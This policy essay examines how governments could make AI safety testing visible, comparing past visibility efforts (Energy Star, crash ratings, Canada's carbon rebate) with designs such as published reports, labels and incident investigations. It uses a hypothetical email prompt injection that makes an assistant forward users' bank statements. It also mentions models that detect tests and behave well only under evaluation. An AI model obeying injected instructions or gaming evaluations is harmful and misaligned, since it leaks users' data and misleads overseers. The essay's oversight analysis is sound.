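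Whether a safeguard needs public attention therefore depends on the safeguard. Voluntary testing can probably survive without it while developers find the testing useful, but stronger measures can't count on that. Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, the bill she introduced with Obernolte in summer 2026, to require developers to report near misses and to let the government pause a model whose maker had failed to control a catastrophic risk. Hashim expects Congress to pass something tougher than the original version in early 2027. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* had advised people who wanted AI legislation to prepare for this period, after the midterms and before the presidential primaries. If the pause power becomes law, industry support won't protect it when it is most useful, because that is when a developer will most want to be rid of it.

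## What happened when other policies were made visible

People have to notice the stronger AI safeguards before they can defend them. Governments have tried to make several other policies more noticeable, and researchers have tested the idea in experiments. Designing visibility into a policy, as the fourth premise proposes, is useful only if people who see the policy then support it and their support helps it survive. There is much less evidence about survival than about support.

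### Photographs of finished repairs

Boston residents can use a phone app to report potholes, graffiti and broken street lights to the city. Before September 2014, when the city had dealt with a request, the resident got back her own photograph and a note that the case was closed. The city then updated the app so workers could add a photograph of the finished job. Some crews did this and others didn't, so residents began receiving these new photographs at different times.

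*Surfacing the Submerged State* (Buell, Porter and Norton, 2021) studied "operational transparency", which means showing people the work others do on their behalf as well as its result. It compared residents who received photographs of that work with residents who didn't. Those who received photographs submitted 60% more requests over the next 13 months, and in 38% more categories. The increase lasted for 11 months.

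Boston wanted more requests because residents who report problems save the city from having to look for them. But reporting a pothole is very different from defending the public works budget. The comparison also has a weakness, because residents could only get a photograph by making a request, so some may have received their first one just as they were becoming keener on the app. The researchers adjusted for lasting differences between residents, but that doesn't account for changes in a resident's enthusiasm over time.

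The photographs seem to have helped only when the city resolved most of a resident's requests. In a 2017 draft, Buell and colleagues fitted a curve showing how the effect of the photographs varied with the share of a resident's requests that the city had resolved. On that curve, photographs added about 0.6 requests a month for a resident with 84% of her requests resolved, and 0.3 for one with all of them resolved. Below about 60%, photographs were associated with fewer requests. Only 3% of the residents who saw photographs fell below that level, so the low end of the curve is uncertain. It is plausible, though, that people still waiting on most of their requests would dislike seeing a photograph of one the city had completed.

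The researchers measured trust separately, using a website about repairs in Boston. According to the draft, they randomly assigned 125 people, whose average age was 23, to see one of three versions. One gave only the number of requests. Another added a map of requests that residents had recently made and the city had recently closed. The third also mapped the large backlog of unresolved requests. People who saw the map without the backlog became 14% more trusting of government and 12% more supportive of it. Those who saw the backlog were neither more nor less trusting than people who saw only the numbers.

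These percentages are imprecise because each group had roughly 40 people. But the backlog result matters to a safety institute, which would have to decide whether to publish the flaws that companies had not fixed as well as those they had. Showing unfinished work kept Boston from gaining extra trust, but didn't leave it with less trust than saying little did.

The draft also included an experiment with a five-minute cartoon in which a government builds a town's sewers, cleans up its air and cuts taxes for home buyers. Among 554 Americans, those who saw the cartoon trusted government more than a control group that watched a video of a computer game, and were more willing to support higher taxes for domestic spending. The researchers then asked participants how much of a $100 gift card they would give to the government in tax if they won it in a raffle. The cartoon made no significant difference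 to their answers.

### Facts that lower support

The Boston photographs contained good news for the people who received them. Mettler and Guardino tested what happens when the facts are less flattering.

In February 2008, researchers asked a national sample of 526 adults about three tax breaks, including the mortgage interest deduction. Some people gave an opinion, answered unrelated questions about sports and entertainment, read a two-sentence description of the deduction and gave their opinion again. Their average support rose by 0.26 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others read the same description but were also told that most of the money went to households with incomes of $100,000 or more, and their average support fell by 0.72 points.

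The fall in support for the deduction came from people on low and moderate incomes. Among the poorest group, opposition rose from 7% to 58%, though that group contained only about 60 people. The views of high earners hardly changed. Support for the Earned Income Tax Credit rose when people learned that it went mainly to low earners. Mettler adds in *Revealing the Submerged State* that people who had no opinion beforehand were more likely to have one afterwards, and that their new opinions made sense given their incomes and political values.

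In *Costly Regressive and Ineffective*, McCabe reports a separate online experiment in which support for the mortgage deduction also fell when people read about its cost or effectiveness. Renters, who can't claim it, were more easily swayed than homeowners.

Making a policy visible therefore informs people rather than simply persuading them. An agency that publicises its work can choose which facts to start with, but its opponents will supply others. The polls on the US centre found that most people respond well to a short description of AI testing. They might respond less well if they heard that voluntary testing gives some of the world's richest companies free expert advice.

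### Signs beside new roads

Few people noticed the tax cut in Barack Obama's 2009 stimulus, but federal rules required every road project it funded to display a sign. In New Jersey, the signs stayed up after the work had finished.

Huet-Vaughn (2019), in *Stimulating the Vote*, found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by about 1.5 percentage points in places near those projects. An earlier draft of the paper compares all 565 New Jersey municipalities across the four elections from 2000 to 2012, and counts 166 as near a project because their centres were within about five kilometres of a sign. The Democratic vote in near and distant places moved in parallel until 2008 and then diverged. Turnout didn't change, so the Democrats probably gained by winning people over rather than by bringing out more supporters.

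The signs may not have caused the shift towards the Democrats. Every project had them, so there were no unmarked road works to compare. Drivers might have been grateful for a smoother road, or local businesses for the extra trade. Huet-Vaughn argues against the economic explanation because places near expensive projects moved no further towards the Democrats than places near cheap ones. That is reasonable evidence against a local boom, but it doesn't show whether voters responded to the signs or to the road works themselves.

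If the effect is real, it is encouraging for public goods such as debris clearance, which won presidents no votes in Healy and Malhotra's study. A sign may help people connect such work to the government that paid for it. But drivers can feel that a road has been resurfaced, whereas people couldn't feel the improvement described on a sign about AI testing.

A policy that wins votes may still not last. Joe Biden's administration put signs on many of its infrastructure projects. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, found that local projects under Biden's infrastructure, computer chip and climate laws were associated with slightly better results for Kamala Harris in 2024, but the difference was far too small to change the outcome. In 2025 Congress ended or shortened many of the climate law's tax credits, although Republican districts had received much of the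 investment.

### Energy Star

Energy Star, the appliance label, is the clearest case of a visible programme that the government tried and failed to end. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1992, and almost 90% of Americans recognise the logo, according to Michigan Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026). The EPA awards the label to the most efficient models, and manufacturers pay outside laboratories to test whether their products qualify.

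In spring 2025 the Trump administration planned to close Energy Star, and the president's budget proposed no money for it. More than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, campaign groups and local governments had signed a letter in April asking the administration to keep the programme. In January 2026 Trump signed a spending law that dedicated just over $33 million to it, which was about ten cents for each American and slightly more than it had received in 2024.

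The package that funded Energy Star passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. It also covered much else, so the votes are weak evidence of how many members cared about the program. The Building Owners and Managers Association, a trade group, gives much of the credit for the funding to two Republicans who led the relevant committees, Mike Simpson in the House and Susan Collins in the Senate. Neither would discuss it with reporters afterwards.

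Business users probably did more than the public to save the programme. Companies and trade groups ran much of the campaign, including firms in property and construction, where Trump had worked for decades. Michigan Public reported that most Americans probably hadn't noticed the disruption, since shops still stocked products with the label. The label shows the programme's name but not the agency's, so some of the 90% who recognise it may think a private company awards it.

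But public recognition of the label helped turn manufacturers into its organised defenders, even if few shoppers ever wrote to Congress. A manufacturer has little reason to pay for a test unless shoppers know what the label means. If almost all of them do, the label helps sell refrigerators, and losing it would waste years of marketing.

Portfolio Manager, another part of Energy Star, has strong support without being famous. It is free software that building owners use to track their energy use. CommercialSearch's *Department of Energy to Oversee Energy Star* reports that owners use Energy Star's benchmarking in about a quarter of American commercial building space. Many cities require owners of large buildings to report their energy use, often through this software. This is the lock-in that Pierson described, and it would have given property firms a reason to defend the programme even if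 shoppers had never heard of the label.

Some opponents thought the government didn't need to run the programme. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that a private company would provide the ratings if people found them useful. Lee Zeldin, who runs the EPA, doubted his agency's estimate that Energy Star had saved Americans more than $500 billion in energy costs. He had some reason to, because although his staff had published their method, nobody can observe what people would have bought without the label.

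Energy Star's position is still unsettled. On 3 March 2026, the EPA agreed to hand leadership to the Department of Energy (DOE). The two agencies released a transition plan on 28 August, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* page. ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026) puts the expected completion in July 2027. The building owners' association supports the move, provided that users keep access and the DOE retains the EPA's expertise (BOMA, 2026).

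Energy Star's funding has not yet followed its transfer from the EPA to the Department of Energy. ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins* describes a House proposal for 2027 that kept funding at about $33 million but still gave it to the EPA. In the autumn, more than 30 business groups led by the National Association of Manufacturers asked Congress to give the Department of Energy at least $33.024 million instead, as 商傳媒's *美國逾30商業團體籲國會 能源之星計畫應直接資助能源部* (2026) reports. The programme had also lost leaders and junior staff at the EPA, which slowed the certification of new products. So far, the people who use Energy Star have been more successful at protecting the label and the software than at protecting the staff who maintain them.

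### Canada's carbon rebate

In 2019 Canada's federal government put a charge on fossil fuels in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own, and returned most of the money to households. About 80% of households in the scheme got back more than they paid in charges. The rebate didn't depend on how much fuel a family bought, so a family could gain more by using less.

Political scientists surveyed the same people in five provinces five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Households in two of the provinces, Ontario and Saskatchewan, received the rebate during 2019. It came as a credit on one adult's income tax return in each household, and many people did not notice it. Soon after the payments, the researchers asked people whether they had received a rebate and how much they thought it was worth. The table gives the results, with amounts in Canadian dollars.

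| | Ontario | Saskatchewan |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who knew they had received a rebate | 55% | 75% |
| Average estimate of the rebate | $149 | $268 |
| Actual average rebate | $217 | $444 |

More than a tenth of people in British Columbia and Alberta thought they had received the federal rebate too, although neither province was in the scheme at that point. In Ontario, support for carbon pricing in the last survey was within two percentage points of its starting level. In Saskatchewan, it rose by five points, to 32%.

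Poor visibility was clearly a problem, but correcting it didn't increase support for carbon pricing. In the fourth survey, the researchers showed a random half of the respondents in the two provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate marked. These people raised their estimates of what they had received, but they also became more likely to think that they paid more than they got back, especially among Conservatives. Perhaps seeing an exact sum on a tax form reminded them of the charge.

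Results were slightly better in Switzerland, which returns part of its carbon tax as a discount on health insurance. The discount was worth 5.35 francs a month in 2019, and 85% of people surveyed that year didn't know they got it. When researchers asked some respondents to find the discount on their own insurance forms, support for the existing tax rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect, but support for a higher tax didn't change.

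The Canadian government later dealt with some of these faults. In July 2022 it began paying the rebate every three months, by bank deposit or cheque. In February 2024 it changed the name from the Climate Action Incentive Payment, which many people would not have connected with a fuel charge, to the Canada Carbon Rebate. It also pressed banks to label the deposits clearly on customers' statements.

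By then the charge had become one of the best-known policies in the country, largely because its opponents had publicised it. In 2019 Ontario's Conservative government ordered petrol stations to put stickers on their pumps showing the cost of the carbon tax per litre but not the rebate. A court struck down the requirement in 2020, but the federal Conservatives later built a national campaign around the slogan "axe the tax".

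The figures supported the government's case. In 2024 Canada's carbon charge added about 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol, or $8.80 to a 50-litre tank. An Ontario family of four received $280 every three months, enough to cover the charge on about 32 tanks, though they probably paid it on their heating gas too. But drivers saw the price of petrol whenever they filled up or passed a petrol station, while the rebate arrived four times a year. Petrol prices also rose for reasons unrelated to the charge, and drivers couldn't easily tell which increases it had caused.

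Mark Carney cancelled the consumer charge on his first day as prime minister, in March 2025, and the last rebates went out in April. His party won an election later that month. The Conservatives had promised to abolish the charge too, so the result doesn't show whether voters missed the money. But no group of recipients had organised to keep the rebates, even though many families lost more than $1,000 a year in payments.

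Carney dropped the consumer carbon charge, which the government had spent years trying to make people notice, but kept the carbon price on large industrial plants. Most Canadians never encounter that price directly and had not noticed it. The Canadian Climate Institute, a research group, had estimated in 2024 that the industrial price would cut emissions far more by 2030 than the consumer charge would.

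A clearer rebate from the start might have done better. The rebate got a clearer name only about a year before the charge ended, when most people had already formed an opinion, and supporters of the governing Liberals were several times more likely than Conservatives to favour the charge. But the Canadian case counts against the idea that people will support a policy as long as its visible benefit is larger than its visible cost. They also have to believe the benefit is larger, and they notice the benefit and the cost at different times.

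### Crash-test ratings

Crash tests show people how well a car would protect its driver, without years of waiting for accident statistics. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, began testing cars for this purpose in 1979. Its original frontal test works like this:

1. NHTSA buys a new car from a dealer, as any customer could.
2. It crashes the car into a solid barrier at 35 miles per hour, faster than the 30 that the legal safety standard required when the programme began.
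3. Sensors in the dummies record the forces on the head, chest and legs.
4. Engineers convert the readings into an estimated chance of serious injury.
5. NHTSA publishes the result as a rating of one to five stars. When it introduced the stars, five meant a chance of 10% or less.

For about fifteen years NHTSA published technical crash-test measurements that few car buyers could interpret. It introduced star ratings after Congress asked for something simpler. Since 2007 carmakers have had to print the ratings on the window stickers of new cars, where buyers see them while they are still choosing.

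Carmakers responded strongly to ratings of this kind. Euro NCAP, a European testing programme backed by governments and motoring clubs, published its first results in 1997. Manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but Volvo's S40 earned them within months. The Rover 100, a small British car designed in the 1970s, got one star. Its sales fell, and Rover had stopped making it by the end of the year.

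Buyers can also learn something about real accidents from the ratings. In a 1994 study, Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, compared drivers in head-on collisions between cars of similar weight. Drivers of cars with good test results were about 20% to 25% less likely to die than drivers of cars with poor ones. Without that kind of check, better ratings might have meant only that carmakers had learned to pass the test.

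Nobody knows how many buyers choose a car mainly for its safety rating, but the number may not have to be large for ratings to influence carmakers. A poor rating gives every competitor something to advertise, and carmakers don't like to be at the bottom of a published table. By the mid-2000s, almost all new cars earned four or five stars in the American frontal crash test, which made the ratings much less useful for comparing cars. NHTSA therefore made high ratings harder to earn from the 2011 model year.

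In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private body funded by insurers, also runs crash tests. In 2012 it introduced a new one that many luxury cars failed. This gives some support to Furchtgott-Roth's argument about Energy Star, because people evidently trust useful private ratings. But insurers save money when fewer drivers get hurt, so they had an unusually good reason to pay for the tests. A private rating also doesn't make people grateful to a regulator.

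The star ratings have not done much to protect NHTSA itself. The agency lost roughly a quarter of its staff in 2025, and that September it postponed a planned update of the ratings by a year. Carmakers advertise the ratings and buyers look at them, but neither group has much reason to follow how many engineers the agency employs.

### What the successes share

In the most successful cases, people could act on what they saw. A Boston resident could report another pothole, and a shopper could pick a different refrigerator or car. The information reached them when they had a decision to make, and it helped them get something they wanted. A Canadian who learned the size of her rebate could use that information only to decide how to vote. Like the labels, the deposit insurance sign at an American bank helps customers make a practical choice, in this case where to keep their money.

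Energy Star and the crash ratings also gave companies a way to profit from doing well. The table shows how the cases differ on these two points.

| Case | What people could do with the information | Companies that gained from it |
|---|---|---|
| Boston repair photographs | Ask for more repairs | None to speak of |
| Stimulus road signs | Vote | Road builders gained from the work, not the signs |
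| Energy Star | Choose a product or compare buildings | Manufacturers, home builders and property owners |
| Canada's carbon rebate | Vote | None |
| Crash-test ratings | Choose a car | Makers of cars with high ratings |

Visibility also built support only when the programmes performed well. Boston's photographs appear to have discouraged residents whose other requests the city had ignored, and the facts about the mortgage deduction turned many people against it. Where visibility helped, the costs were also easy to accept. Energy Star is voluntary and uses very little tax money, and car buyers don't see the cost of safety features separately from the car's price. By contrast, Canada's charge was at least as visible as the rebate, and usually more so.

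Unlike Canada's charge, none of the successes had become a symbol of one party. The stimulus signs may be a partial exception, since they seem to have won votes for the Democrats, but the spending they advertised was always temporary. Energy Star was the only programme with a famous label that faced a direct threat of closure, and public recognition of the label mattered mostly because it was worth money to businesses.

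## Ways to make AI safeguards visible, and their costs

The fourth premise is that governments can make AI safeguards visible without unacceptable expense or side effects. Several designs could show people that testing happens and who does it, and most would be cheap compared with the testing itself. The side effects are more serious than the expense, such as people trusting a label too much or companies refusing to hand over their next model.

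To compare the designs, suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads its users' email and acts on it. Testers at a safety institute hide an instruction in an email, and in 120 of 300 attempts the assistant forwards the user's bank statements to a stranger. The company changes the assistant, the testers try another 300 times, and the trick never works. The assistant goes on sale a week later, and its users don't know about the flaw.

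### A legal duty to publish results

A law could require the institute to publish a short report on every model it tests, in the same form each time and by a fixed deadline. The report might give the model version, the kinds of attack tested, how often each worked before and after the company's changes, and what the testers hadn't tried. If the law didn't cover every test, officials could publish only the flattering results.

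The Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines, already has a duty like this. Since 2007, federal law has required the agency to post its reviews of a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approving it, with trade secrets removed. But a drug company can't sell its product without that approval, while an AI company that dislikes an institute's reports can stop cooperating.

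Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would instead require model cards (documents describing a model), independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Those duties would fall on developers, so they wouldn't have stopped the administration from halting the US centre's reports on models.

Someone who looked up the institute's report on the email assistant would learn that testers had hijacked the assistant in 40% of attempts, and that the attack stopped working after the company's fix. The report provides good traceability because it connects a government action to a result. Few users would look it up, though journalists and companies choosing an assistant for their staff might.

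### A label where people use the model

A label would reach people who never read reports. A line under a chatbot's text box could name the government institute that tested it, the version tested and the date, with a link to the results. All users would see that the chatbot had been tested, but only the few who followed the link would learn about any flaws the institute found.

In 2024 Singapore's government announced a similar plan for guidelines under which developers of AI apps would tell users about testing and known limits, much as medicines carry safety labels. Governments have more experience with security labels for connected devices, such as home cameras and baby monitors, and the American and Singaporean versions have fared very differently.

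The Biden administration announced the American label, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, in July 2023. It is a shield logo for devices that meet security standards, with a code that shoppers can scan for details such as how long the maker will provide security support. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the programme. The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) made participation voluntary. The FCC had said in its earlier proposal that the label's success would depend on a willing partnership with industry. The commissioners approved the programme unanimously, and the White House (2025) announced the label's launch in January 2025.

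No product carried the Cyber Trust Mark label by December 2026. The FCC paused the programme in June 2025 because UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead it, had ties to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL was part of a joint venture with a Chinese firm and had testing sites in China. Anne Neuberger, a former Biden adviser, argued that the government could simply require UL to test outside China, Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports. UL stepped down in December 2025, and in April 2026 the FCC named the ioXt Alliance as its replacement (FCC, 2026).

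The security requirements, tests and public list of approved products for the FCC's Cyber Trust Mark program were still unsettled at the end of October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*. The commissioner now in charge wants labels on products in 2027, about four years after the program was announced.

Singapore launched its cybersecurity label in 2020, and 870 products had earned it by mid-February 2026, according to the digital ministry's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (MDDI, 2026). The label shows one of four levels and is voluntary except for home routers, which must reach Level 1 now and Level 2 under rules expected by the end of 2027. Japan and Singapore began recognising each other's labels in June 2026 (Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition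 of IoT cybersecurity labels*, 2026).

Singapore's experience suggests that a government can get security labels onto products and tighten the standard later. We can't tell from it whether the label would survive a government that opposed it, because the same party has ruled Singapore since before independence. The American label stalled in a dispute over who should run it, despite support from both parties. A label for AI could easily run into the same dispute, since almost any organisation able to test advanced models has ties to a developer, a government or both.

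Companies with poor results will also avoid a voluntary label. Restaurants in England can choose whether to display their food hygiene ratings, and about two-thirds do. In Wales, where the law requires them to, about nine in ten do.

### Yearly counts of problems fixed before release

Institutes and developers could publish a yearly count of the problems they found, sorted by type and seriousness, showing how many were fixed before release, how many were fixed afterwards and how many are still open. California's yearly summaries won't do this because they will cover incidents but not flaws that companies fixed in time. Our hypothetical flaw might appear as one of 31 ways to hijack an assistant, 28 of which companies had fixed before release. A user couldn't tell whether any of them affected the product she uses.

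The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, publishes a count like this. It announced that it stopped 6,678 guns at airport checkpoints in 2024, more than nine in ten of them loaded. The count makes prevention vivid, but it doesn't measure how much screeners missed. In 2015, leaked test results showed that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

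An institute could estimate how many flaws it had missed by having two teams test the same model independently. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are so hard to find that both teams tend to miss them, but it would still be more informative than the number found alone.

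Someone would also have to check the companies' figures, since a company could change its total by splitting or combining flaws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes California's approach to AI risk as one in which companies disclose evidence and government bodies verify it. A yearly count would suit that approach if the state could inspect the underlying records.

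### Public investigations of serious incidents

After a serious incident, an independent body could demand records, publish what happened and say which safeguards failed or worked. Aviation has investigators like this as well as confidential reports. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a similar National Algorithms Safety Board.

In 2026 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security lapses. According to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), both companies sent some, but neither sent everything the members had asked for. Two days later, according to Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026), Reuters revealed the hijacking of the German website, which OpenAI officials had known about for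 weeks and kept quiet. An investigator with a legal right to the records could have asked for a list of all such incidents.

The US briefly had a public investigator for hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up under a 2021 executive order, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from reading senior officials' email. Microsoft soon tied part of its executives' pay to security. The board had no power to compel evidence. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies.

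An investigator would have nothing to report about the email assistant, because nobody was harmed. But if a rival released an assistant with the same flaw, without government testing, and thousands of people's bank statements leaked, the investigator could report that testers had caught the problem in the first product. That would be the best publicity a safety institute could get, but it depends on a disaster at another company.

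The investigator should be separate from the institute. In July 2026, the UK institute's own test let AI agents act against real people and organisations, so an investigations team inside the institute would have been examining its colleagues.

### A complaint service that reports back

If an AI system leaked a user's data, she could report the leak to a public body and get a case number. The body would pass the report to the company, set a deadline for a reply and tell her the outcome. She would know that the government had acted on her own problem, which none of the other designs could offer most people.

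The CFPB's complaint service works roughly this way for banks. The existing routes for AI guarantee less. The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account, but the article that gives this right doesn't require the authority to report the outcome. North Carolina plans to let people comment on the state's own AI systems. Gaikwad and colleagues recommend that such a service say who may submit a concern, which office receives it, what that office can do and when a reply is due.

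The service would be poor at showing people the harms that safeguards prevent, since the email assistant's users had nothing to complain about. But if a customer had complained that the company's previous assistant was forwarding emails strangely, and her complaint had prompted the test, the service could tell her so. Ordinary users could not report dangers such as AI-designed pathogens in this way, because they would not notice them in advance.

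Most complaints would probably be about wrong answers, unwanted refusals and subscription charges. A testing centre with a budget of $10 million a year couldn't handle many of them. Leaving most people waiting might discourage them, as Boston's unfinished repairs did, so a consumer protection agency would be better suited to run the service.

The table uses the same scale as the earlier comparison of the three government bodies.

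| Design | Visibility | Traceability | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish results | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Label on the product | High | Medium: names the tester, but the results are a click away | Low |
| Yearly counts | Medium | Low for any one product | Low |
| Public investigations | High after an incident | High after an incident | High for victims only |
| Complaint service | High for people who complain | High for people who complain | High for people who complain |

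The features most relevant to people's lives work only after something has gone wrong. A label linked to standard reports would be most useful for showing problems that were fixed in time.

### The clearinghouse proposal

All five designs need somebody trustworthy to do the testing or check the figures. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a September memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a new federal body to organise this. It would work as follows:

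1. The clearinghouse accredits private auditing firms that meet minimum standards.
2. AI developers that opt in pay fees, which fund the audits.
3. The clearinghouse chooses which auditor examines which developer.
4. The government oversees the auditing firms.

The memo argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by outside testers they picked. This leaves out the government institutes, though companies do choose whether to work with them. The memo proposes that private firms do the auditing because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

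Good evidence supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the results can't be attributed to neutral assignment alone.

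Gujarat's factories had to be audited, though, whereas a developer that expects bad results can stay out of an opt-in scheme. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund for independent assessors, but acknowledges that funding is only part of the answer. It also calls for professional rules and structural checks, such as having a second person review the work.

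The clearinghouse's main recommendations cover who does the testing and who pays for it. Users of the email assistant would hear about the flaw only if the auditor's findings also became public. Even then, they might credit a private firm, as people do with other submerged policies, unless the report made clear that a government body had chosen the auditor.

### Which costs have a remedy

Whenever people object to publicity, the suggested remedies are to publish less detail and to give the tester more independence. Each addresses only some of the drawbacks of publicity.

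| Cost | Does less detail help? | Does independence help? |
|---|---|---|
| People trust the label too much | No, it makes this worse | A little |
| Developers train to the test | Yes, if testers keep the questions secret | A little |
| Details help attackers | Mostly | No |
| Companies withdraw from voluntary tests | Partly | No |
| Politicians shape the results | No, it makes this worse | Mostly, if it lasts |

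**Telling users that a safeguard was tested can give false assurance if they take "tested" to mean "safe".** The testers of the email assistant saw no successful attacks in 300 attempts after the fix. If the attack still worked 1% of the time, they would have had about a 5% chance of seeing that result (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. If criminals sent a million such emails, a rate just below 1% would mean almost 10,000 successes. The test also covered only the attack the testers thought of.

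Device labels offer some ways to limit the misunderstanding. Singapore's labels show a level instead of a simple pass, and entries in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, a list of approved products, expire after three years. The FCC has also proposed three-year renewals and may require more frequent checks on baby monitors and home cameras, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Three years would be far too long for a chatbot, which may change several times in a single year. An AI label would have to expire whenever the company significantly changed the model or its protections.

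Legislators can be falsely reassured too. Gaikwad and colleagues warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which published lists and plans build trust in a government's use of AI before anyone can challenge that use. They present this as a risk to test and haven't shown that it happens. An honest label can reduce false reassurance but can't eliminate it, because a label short enough to read leaves out most of what matters.

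A company that knows a test's questions can train its product to score higher without making it much safer. Testers can publish the method and the score but keep the questions secret and change them often. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, has launched a programme that evaluates models on data their developers haven't seen (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, though less reliably than people could. A model that behaves well only in tests would get a good rating even from an independent tester. Crash testers don't usually have this problem, but Volkswagen created a version of it in emissions testing by programming diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests.

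**Reports could help attackers**, but leaving out some details would prevent most of this. The institute could report that testers had hijacked the email assistant through incoming email, but not publish the email itself. It could also wait until the company had fixed the flaw and rivals had checked their own products. Waiting works less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't fix copies that people already have. For those models, the institute might have to leave out the method permanently.

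Publishing test results by company could lead some companies to withdraw from voluntary testing. Those with the worst results would have the most reason to leave, so the published record would come to look better than the industry was. Leaving out names would keep more companies in, but users would not learn how each company did, which is what they most want to know.

The British experience is fairly reassuring. The UK institute publishes unflattering results about OpenAI's models, and OpenAI still lets it test them. In 2026, OpenAI also asked American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, ABC News reports. But one company's goodwill is weak protection. Companies may also worry about being sued over the safety their label implies. Wiley notes that the FCC doesn't protect makers of labelled devices from such lawsuits. Legal protection would attract more companies but give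 them less reason to be careful about their claims.

Only compulsory testing would fully solve the problem, but there are partial steps towards it. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the riskiest models need to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the law behind it.

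**Political interference.** A president who wants credit for making AI safe has a reason to publicise good results and delay bad ones. This is easier when less is published. A fixed timetable and a standard format make it harder, which is one reason many countries announce the release dates of their economic statistics in advance. In 2017 Britain's statistics office also stopped showing ministers its figures before publication.

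Such rules don't protect the people who produce the numbers. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. Private auditors would be harder for a president to dismiss, but they would depend on the industry they audit for their fees. Politicians also have less reason to fund a testing body if its independence keeps them from taking credit for it.

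On balance, the fourth premise looks right for standard reports and verified counts, which can be useful without including dangerous details. It is more doubtful for simple safety ratings, because they lead to the most misplaced trust, though they also reach far more people.

### How long visibility and redress last

Governments could introduce many of these measures by executive order or statute. In a November 2026 study of governments' own use of AI, Gaikwad and colleagues compare how long such measures last. They distinguish "visibility" (records of which AI systems a government runs) from redress (a person's ability to learn that AI affected a decision, challenge the decision and have it corrected).

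| Type of measure | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility by executive order | US agencies must list their uses of AI, from December 2020 | Lasted through two changes of president |
| Redress by executive decision | A 2024 US memorandum added notice, opt-out, human review and appeal | The April 2025 replacement dropped notice and opt-out |
| Redress by statute | The EU's AI Act | Still law, but the EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 |

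They conclude that visibility by executive order was quick to introduce and lasted, redress by executive decision was quick but easy to revoke, and redress by statute was slow but durable. This conclusion rests on a handful of cases that don't fit it neatly. The 2025 memorandum kept appeals and human oversight, so the executive revoked only part of the redress. It is too early to tell whether the EU's postponed duties will last. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before the original took effect, although the new version still gives people notice, correction and human review.

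The finding about visibility is the riskiest one to apply to AI testing. A report on a company's new model can upset the company, the White House or both, while a list of the government's own software embarrasses few people. The US centre's reports on models stopped within months of an executive order, and the Cyber Safety Review Board lasted less than three years. Both cases suggest that a statute should require test results to be published.

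The wording of the statute would matter too. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty that an agency owes to its superiors from a right that a member of the public can enforce. North Carolina's agencies, for example, must notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but the document that sets this requirement says that nobody can enforce it. If a publication law were also unenforceable, an institute could miss its deadlines without consequence.

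Even an enforceable right to information can be too vague. Protect Democracy sued under freedom of information law over the White House's testing framework but did not obtain the key documents, The Information reported. If the law listed the figures an institute had to publish and when they were due, a judge could more easily tell whether officials had complied.
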